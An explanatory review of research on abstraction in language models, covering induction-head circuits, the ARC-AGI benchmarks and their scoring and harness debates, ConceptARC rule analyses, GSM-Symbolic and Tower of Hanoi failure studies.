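2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of roles. After A and B, they predict another A.
3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that has the role A in the current example, which is "key", and the model outputs it.

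Yang and colleagues gathered causal evidence by copying the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another with a different rule or different words, and checking whether the output changed as each head's supposed function implied. They also switched heads off and found that the model did worse. In effect, A and B are variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network would need variables to be systematic, and here they emerged in a model trained on ordinary text. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) likewise reports that language models represent the relation between two things as well as the things themselves.

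Patterns like A B A depend only on which words are the same, but most letter-string problems also depend on alphabetical order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) extends the method to letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. To test the first two stages, it pairs prompts that start with the same letters but follow different rules. One rule replaces the last letter with the next in the alphabet, and the other replaces the first letter with the previous one. If a head carries the rule, copying its activity from one prompt into the other should push the answer towards the copied rule. To test retrieval, it pairs prompts with the same rule but different letters, so the copied activity should change the letters in the answer.

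The two small models in that study, from the Gemma and Qwen families, had largely mastered the "next letter" rule after two examples, but the "previous letter" rule was harder, even in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples such as b c d changing to a c d, Gemma always copied the unchanged third letter correctly, but it replaced the first letter with the one before it only 23.6% of the time.

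## The ARC-AGI puzzles and their three versions

Letter-string puzzles reuse the same few rules, so a solver who knows the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" only has to recognize it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of visual puzzles in which each puzzle has its own rule. They accompanied his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can make a program very good at Go by giving it enough practice or building in enough knowledge, but we can infer little from its skill about how it would cope with a different game.

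Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the knowledge a system starts with and the experience it receives. Suppose two players who know nothing about a card game reach the same standard, one after three hands and the other after three million. The first player is more intelligent by this definition. But if that player had studied the rules the day before, the comparison would not show which of them was more intelligent.

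A test based on this definition therefore has to control both prior knowledge and experience. Chollet's puzzles use no words and rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that a thing stays one object as it moves. Each puzzle gives only a few examples.

### A sample puzzle

Each example consists of two coloured grids, an input and an output, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns every input into its output, and then draw the output for a new input. Here is an invented puzzle in this format, with all objects on a black background:

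| Grid | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red object of 3 cells on the left, blue object of 5 cells on the right | The blue object turns yellow |
| Example 2 | Green object of 6 cells on the left, blue object of 2 cells on the right | The green object turns yellow |
| Test | Blue object of 4 cells on the left, red object of 7 cells in the middle, green object of 2 cells on the right | ? |

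The first example fits at least three rules: turn blue objects yellow, turn the object on the right yellow, or turn the largest object yellow. In the second example the blue object on the right stays blue, which leaves only the rule about size. The largest object in the test grid is red, and the solver should turn it yellow. No example showed a red object changing, so a solver who remembered only which colours had changed would get this wrong. A solver who turned every object of more than four cells yellow would get it right, so you can't tell from a correct grid which rule the solver used.

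### ARC-AGI-1 and the first reasoning models

Chollet called his collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which he and his colleagues define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the example outputs. By early 2024 the best score was still about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the second version of the test, although developers had scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 in the meantime. Language models used directly did much worse. Chollet, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024.

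Chollet and Mike Knoop then set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly contest. In 2024 many of the leading teams used test-time training, in which a system trains its network a little further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The foundation later reported that this technique reached 53.5%. A team called MindsAI scored 55.5%.

In December 2024 o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 75.7% on private puzzles while staying within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. Chollet, who had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks, wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

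*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, argues that base language models retrieve and interpolate patterns from their training data, and notes that even the newest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models, by contrast, can adapt to puzzles they have not seen, which is good evidence that they do more than base models of a similar size. But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so the format was familiar to it, and an improvement that takes 172 times the computation is not very efficient.

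### ARC-AGI-2 and the problem of dense practice

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so that a solver might have to apply several in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take an average of about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people who had no training, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that every puzzle was solved by at least two people.

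*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A team at the chip company NVIDIA built it by training a model of 4 billion weights on artificially generated puzzles and then using test-time training. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the large commercial models, which were improving faster. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

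A year later both routes had led to high scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and 98.5% for several companies' models on ARC-AGI-1. The contest results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, which nobody had won before.

The foundation itself doubts that the commercial models' scores on the two grid versions measure adaptation alone. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format and solve them, check the solutions by program, and train the model on the correct ones, repeating the process until it has practised on millions of puzzles. A private puzzle would then resemble many that the model had already solved, so the model could solve it by interpolation. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that something like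 this happened. ARC files store each colour as a number, and the foundation's prompt gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or the colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the ARC colour code.

This shows that Gemini had encountered ARC puzzles in training, but not whether it had practised on millions of similar ones or how much such practice contributed to its score. NVIDIA's team did train on generated puzzles and still scored only 24%, though with a small model. The foundation concluded that private puzzles must differ in kind from the public ones, as well as be secret.

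### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation moved from puzzles to a set of 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours, and on each turn presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". An easy first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

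In a grid puzzle, the solver receives all the evidence at the start, but in these games the player has to gather it by trying an action, watching what changes and deciding what to try next. The player must also work out the goal. A player who sees a small square and a ring of the same colour may guess that the square belongs in the ring, but has to move it there to find out.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. Only 25 of the games are public, and they are easier than the other 110 and mostly work differently. Past the introductory levels, a player making random moves should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The designers also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

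ARC Prize (2026) announced the launch of ARC-AGI-3 with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried, not that a typical person completes them all. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. In the spring, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

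### How the efficiency score works

The foundation scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the model took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Without squaring, 20 actions would score 50%, so squaring penalizes trial and error much more heavily. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions. To limit costs, the foundation normally stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so in practice a model that needed 100 would be stopped at 50 and score zero for the level.

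Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low total can mean that a model solved many levels slowly or that it solved only the early ones.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. By April 2026 the foundation had changed it to the median of the players who completed the level. Under the old rule, a single lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. In at least one level, the shortest solution depended on an early choice that a player could get right only by luck. Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 14. A model that took 20 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one. The foundation also raised the maximum score for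 a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. It said the two changes together made a difference of half a percentage point, which is too small to explain the later rise in scores.

That rise began in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

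### What the harness lets a model remember

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. The foundation had planned to use as minimal a harness as possible because it believed a generally intelligent system should not need outside help designed for the task. It had also seen that such help could be misleading. With a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked with three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a further game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

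But even a minimal harness determines what the model remembers. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at most.

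OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as developers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for all companies and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses a company's own memory features, which also carry over the model's hidden reasoning between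 turns and compact long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three newer models' scores with the standard harness come from Faisal. The foundation's results page does not list the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since Fable's score with the standard harness is lower. Fable 5.2 is ahead with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with the adapter.

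One argument for the standard score is fairness, since every model gets the same interface and differences between scores therefore reflect differences between models. The foundation also points out that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to win, and that a capable system should be able to decide what to write down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas the product on sale is a model. It also corrects a comparison, printed by many outlets including TNW, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

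On the other side, deleting a model's reasoning after each move is a strange way to test whether it can learn from experience. The people in the foundation's study kept their memories from one move to the next. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and sells them that way. Astra's scores at different settings also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with private reasoning off, far more than it scored on the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. On the standard harness, it did better with private reasoning off (35.2%) than at the low setting (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible text, which the harness does not delete.

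The adapter score is the better measure of whether these systems form abstractions. The adapter adds memory but no information about the games, so the model still has to discover the rules and the goal itself. The standard score is more useful for comparing models and for seeing how well they choose what to note down, but it understates what they can learn. Both scores measure a model together with its setup, since the standard harness also determines what the model remembers.

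### Astra's notes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes that Astra carried from turn to turn. The model invented a compact notation for each game. In a game with parts that extend and retract, it planned with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts and the other numbers are lengths. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

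Such notes leave out almost everything in a picture of 4,096 cells and keep the few quantities that matter for winning. The entry for "extend" applies wherever the part is and however long it is. The notes fit the definition of an abstraction well, and nobody had told Astra which quantities to track. Researchers have not edited the notes to see whether Astra's moves change, so there is no direct proof that it relied on them. But the standard harness deletes private reasoning, so anything Astra worked out on one turn could affect its later moves only through the visible record.

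The foundation also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs measure what the model and its programs can do together.

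### The forecast about efficiency

Before the launch, the foundation expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a system that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person would. This was reasonable at the time, given the results of a 2025 preview contest. The two best systems mostly searched through possible actions for a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

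Astra proved the forecast wrong. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods. The leading models, by contrast, tend either to fail to infer how a game works or to infer it and then play about as efficiently as people.

The human standard was the median among players who completed a level. This excludes players who got stuck, so Astra did better than a fairly capable group. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

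Chollet's definition takes account of all the experience behind a skill, but the efficiency score counts only actions within the new game. People bring years of experience with objects and games, and Astra brings training on far more text than anyone could read. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic did not explain Claude Opus 5's jump in July, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* described targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. Astra's result therefore shows that a heavily trained model can learn an unfamiliar game in few moves, but not that it acquires skills as efficiently as a person when the prior learning of both is counted.

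Even if a model had practiced on similar games, its result would still not come from stored answers, because the private games have their own mechanics, which the model has to discover while it plays. As with the invented languages, training may have taught the model a general procedure, in this case for exploring small grid games, and that procedure might not work on other kinds of problem.

The foundation said at the launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when Astra came close to one, calling the result meaningful progress towards generalization. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is seldom true outside a game. The foundation also never used a single test as its standard for AGI. In 2025 it wrote that AGI would arrive when nobody could find any more tasks that are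 easy for people and hard for AI. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks meant to require new ideas. The foundation announced the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before any model came near a full score, though some will see the new version as moving the goalposts.

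## Right answers from unintended rules on ConceptARC

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied which rules models use on grid puzzles. They asked the models to state their rules as well as draw their answers, then sorted the rules by hand. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set in the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but easier. The study first appeared online in October 2025 under another title.

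*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes two problems with Chollet's collection. Many of its puzzles were hard even for people, which could hide real progress by machines, and a correct answer to one puzzle gave little evidence that the solver could use the same idea elsewhere. ConceptARC has ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 items.

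The puzzles for a single concept vary widely. In one puzzle on sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they differ. A shortcut that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on all ten in its group.

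In 2023 people solved 91% of the items within three tries, and GPT-4 solved at most 25%. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 33% in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* by giving it fuller instructions and a solved example. Since people see the puzzles as pictures, the researchers also tested a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It solved 25% of the 48 simplest items, compared with 69% for GPT-4 in text and 95% for people.

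### Accuracy in text and in images

Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, each grid is a table of digits that stand for colours, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. In the image version, the models receive coloured pictures. The models had one attempt at each item, with or without the ability to write and run Python programs.

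| Correct grids, medium reasoning effort | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who worked from images, got 73.0% right on their first attempt. So o3 did slightly better than people when given text and far worse when given images. Python helped o3 with images, probably because o3 could use it to run image-processing software. Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers also accepted correct grids in other formats.

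### Four rules for one puzzle

Beger and colleagues called a rule correct-intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designers intended, correct-unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples. One team member classified each rule and a second reviewed it. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of independent annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

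In one puzzle, the solver should remove only the top and bottom objects. An invented grid with four objects shows how the stated rules differ. From top to bottom, the objects are yellow with 5 cells, blue with 3, red with 4 and green with 4. The color codes are 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

| Solver | Stated rule, shortened | Type | Objects it removes here |
|---|---|---|---|
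| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended | Yellow and green |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended | Yellow and green |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour code, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended | Blue and red |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect | Blue |

Gemini's rule fitted the puzzle's examples because the top and bottom objects happened to come first in its ordering. They did not come first in the test grid, so Gemini got it wrong.

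An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a single row of colours, coded as numbers, and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. In the row 2 5 7, where each value appears once, this rule returns 5, which is also the middle value. In the row 5 2 7, it would still return 5, although the middle value is 2. Claude's answer to the test item was correct, so a score based only on output grids would count it as a success at finding the centre.

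### How often each type occurred

The researchers classified the rules from all three models in the setting with Python. For correct grids in the text version, the shares were as follows:

| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
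| People (from images) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

More than a quarter of o3's correct grids therefore came with a rule that missed the intended concept. In text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended abstraction. Across all items, o3 drew the correct grid for 75.6% but stated the intended rule for about 57%. For Gemini, the figures were 60.4% and about 46%. Accuracy did not overstate how often Claude found the intended abstraction. Claude stated the intended rule for about 57% of items and drew the correct grid for 55%, because it often found the rule and then made a mistake in applying it.

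When the tasks were given as images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of items but drew only 5.8% of the grids correctly. The figures were 40.0% and 29.2% for o3, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Someone who looked only at the grids would have concluded that Gemini lacked concepts it had described correctly.

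The comparison with people is less secure. The 2023 study collected rules only for correct answers, and many were too vague to classify. If all the unclear rules had missed the intended concept, the human share of such rules would be 26.1%, close to o3's 27.2%. That is unlikely, since 91.1% of the rules clear enough to classify were correct-intended.

The shares also describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 items, without Python, and the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs for only about 55% of the items.

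### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model could find its answer in one way and then state a different rule that merely sounds plausible. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that the model drew. The rule and grid matched more than 90% of the time in every setting they examined, including when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, but different rules can lead to the same grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) searches for programs that would produce the wrong answers given to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and typically finds several for each answer. Causal interventions could provide stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot perform them on o3, Gemini or Claude.

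*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work back from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 drew the correct grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. But GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks for only 47% of the puzzles, Gemini for 58% and Claude for 38%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

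The models sometimes wrote a correct program in one task and gave an answer that contradicted it in another. Each task was a separate conversation, so the model had to find the rule again and may have found a different one. A correctly stated rule is therefore weak evidence that the model will use that rule again.

The large drop partly follows from requiring five successes. A solver with an independent 90% chance on each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had already passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2% of trials with five attempts at a single kind of task. On those puzzles, most of the failures came from general unreliability, and fewer from trouble applying a rule in a new way. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and the study has no formal human scores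 for comparison.

### Colour codes as evidence

In the text version, the model receives digits, which have an order, so Gemini used a real property of its input when it sorted by colour code. People might do the same if they saw tables of digits instead of pictures, but Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had used high scores on this encoding to argue that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the scores alone do not support that conclusion.

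They also checked whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits by replacing each one with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1. This left every rule about colours and shapes unchanged. The model's accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The model may have been using numerical shortcuts, or it may have had more practice at reading grids of digits. It still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in symbols, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

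### Whether an abstraction must be humanlike

An "intended" rule is one the human designers had in mind. Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules as different from the ones people were meant to find, but not as wrong. This leaves open whether a model that uses an unintended rule has failed to form an abstraction or has formed a different one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes anthropocentric bias as missing or dismissing a model's ability because the model does not achieve it in a recognizably human way, or holding models to standards that people would not meet. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf write that researchers readily question whether a model's success shows an ability, but seldom whether its failure shows the lack of one. The comparison of rules and grids in the image version is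 a useful exception to this neglect of failures.

A rule need not be humanlike to apply to new cases. How widely it applies is what matters, and the unintended rules differ greatly in this. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude used a rule that is clearly a shortcut. It identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples and would have worked on all three test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense.

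In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule treated an empty area as outside if it connected to the edge of the grid. This rule is harder to dismiss than the density rule, because being able to reach the edge without crossing a boundary is a good general definition of being outside for containers of any shape, size or colour. Beger and colleagues nevertheless list it as a stand-in for the concept of containment. Counting it together with the density rule makes the share of correct-unintended rules a poor measure of how often the models failed to abstract. A better measure would apply each stated rule to new grids where the shortcuts and the intended concept give different answers.

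There are still good reasons to ask whether a model's concepts match people's. Chollet proposed ARC as a measure of "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", so human concepts are a fair standard when ARC is used that way. Beger and colleagues add that people will find it easier to work with systems that share their concepts. Neither reason implies that only human concepts are genuine abstractions.

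### 1,600 new puzzles

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published a larger set of puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Their program builds each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to perform on them. For example, it can combine a rectangle surrounded by dots with "select what is inside" and "turn it green". They generated 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with three examples and ten test grids per puzzle, and checked all of them by hand.

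The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been independent across grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly or had no usable rule, it would have solved all ten in every puzzle where it solved any. The results lie between these extremes, as one would expect if the model often found a rule that worked for only some grids, or applied a good rule unreliably.

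The same model scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, although Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles no harder. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the model may have trained on them. The format also matters. On "count", the model scored 91% on the original puzzles and 33% on the new ones, which show the count as stripes drawn over the input grid instead of as a separate bar.

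Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity just after the third example. They measured how often two puzzles with the same label produced more similar activity than two puzzles with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with similar layouts produced the most similar activity. In later layers, puzzles with the same operation did, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. At the peak, the figure was 73.4% for operations and 64.5% for the benchmark's concepts. The figure for operations fell only to 71.6% when the comparison was restricted to puzzles whose grids looked alike, so visual similarity explains little of the result.

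The model therefore represents something that quite different puzzles share, but it groups them more by the operation needed to solve them than by ideas such as "inside and outside". This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers changed. There is also no comparable measurement for people, who might also group these puzzles by operation.

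Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that others could reproduce the results. Neither their study nor the earlier ones on ConceptARC included the commercial models that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026. The low scores on the new puzzles and the failures with images in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about what those models can do.

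## The Tower of Hanoi and long chains of steps

A solver who has found the rule of a grid puzzle can usually apply it quickly. Other problems require applying a single rule hundreds of times, and a solver who knows the rule can still make a mistake along the way. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely on long enough problems of this kind, which set off a dispute about what the failures meant. Some of the same researchers had earlier made a similar argument about school arithmetic.

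### School arithmetic with altered details

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems. Models might have seen its test questions in training, so *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark.

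| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

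Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The effect of changing names and numbers is weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed and critics argued that the researchers had used the wrong statistical test. The researchers accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more, even for o1-preview. But pupils also learn to expect every detail in a word problem to matter, so without human scores we can't tell how much people's scores would drop too. All four models are now obsolete.

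### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.
- **Checker jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding into the empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
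- **River crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple general solution. To move three disks to the right-hand peg, you move the two smaller ones to the middle, then the largest to the right, then the two smaller ones on top of it. Two disks take 3 moves, so three take 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

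The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart that was not trained for reasoning.

On small puzzles, the versions without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning versions or better, or nearly so, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning versions began to fail at seven or eight disks.

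The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. This surprised them, because following a method should take less work than finding one. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI critic Gary Marcus took the result as further evidence that such models cannot reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

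### How small errors add up

One wrong move makes the whole solution wrong. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of getting all m moves right is pᵐ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
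| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost no ten-disk ones, using the same method for both. The drop looks sudden partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. So a score of zero on ten disks does not show that a model lacks the rule.

But a constant error rate does not explain everything that Apple found. At 99% reliability, the first error would come after about 100 moves on average, which is roughly where the models went wrong with ten disks. But the same rate predicts a 73% success rate with five disks, where Claude was nearly perfect. It also predicts that the number of disks should not affect when the first error comes, yet Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The formula also does not explain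 why the chains of thought became shorter.

In river crossing, by contrast, most models already failed with three pairs of actors and agents, where the solution takes only 11 moves. To score as low as 4% through independent slips, a model would have to get a quarter of its moves wrong. It is more likely that the models had trouble finding a solution or following the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, which would fit the view that the models depend on familiar examples.

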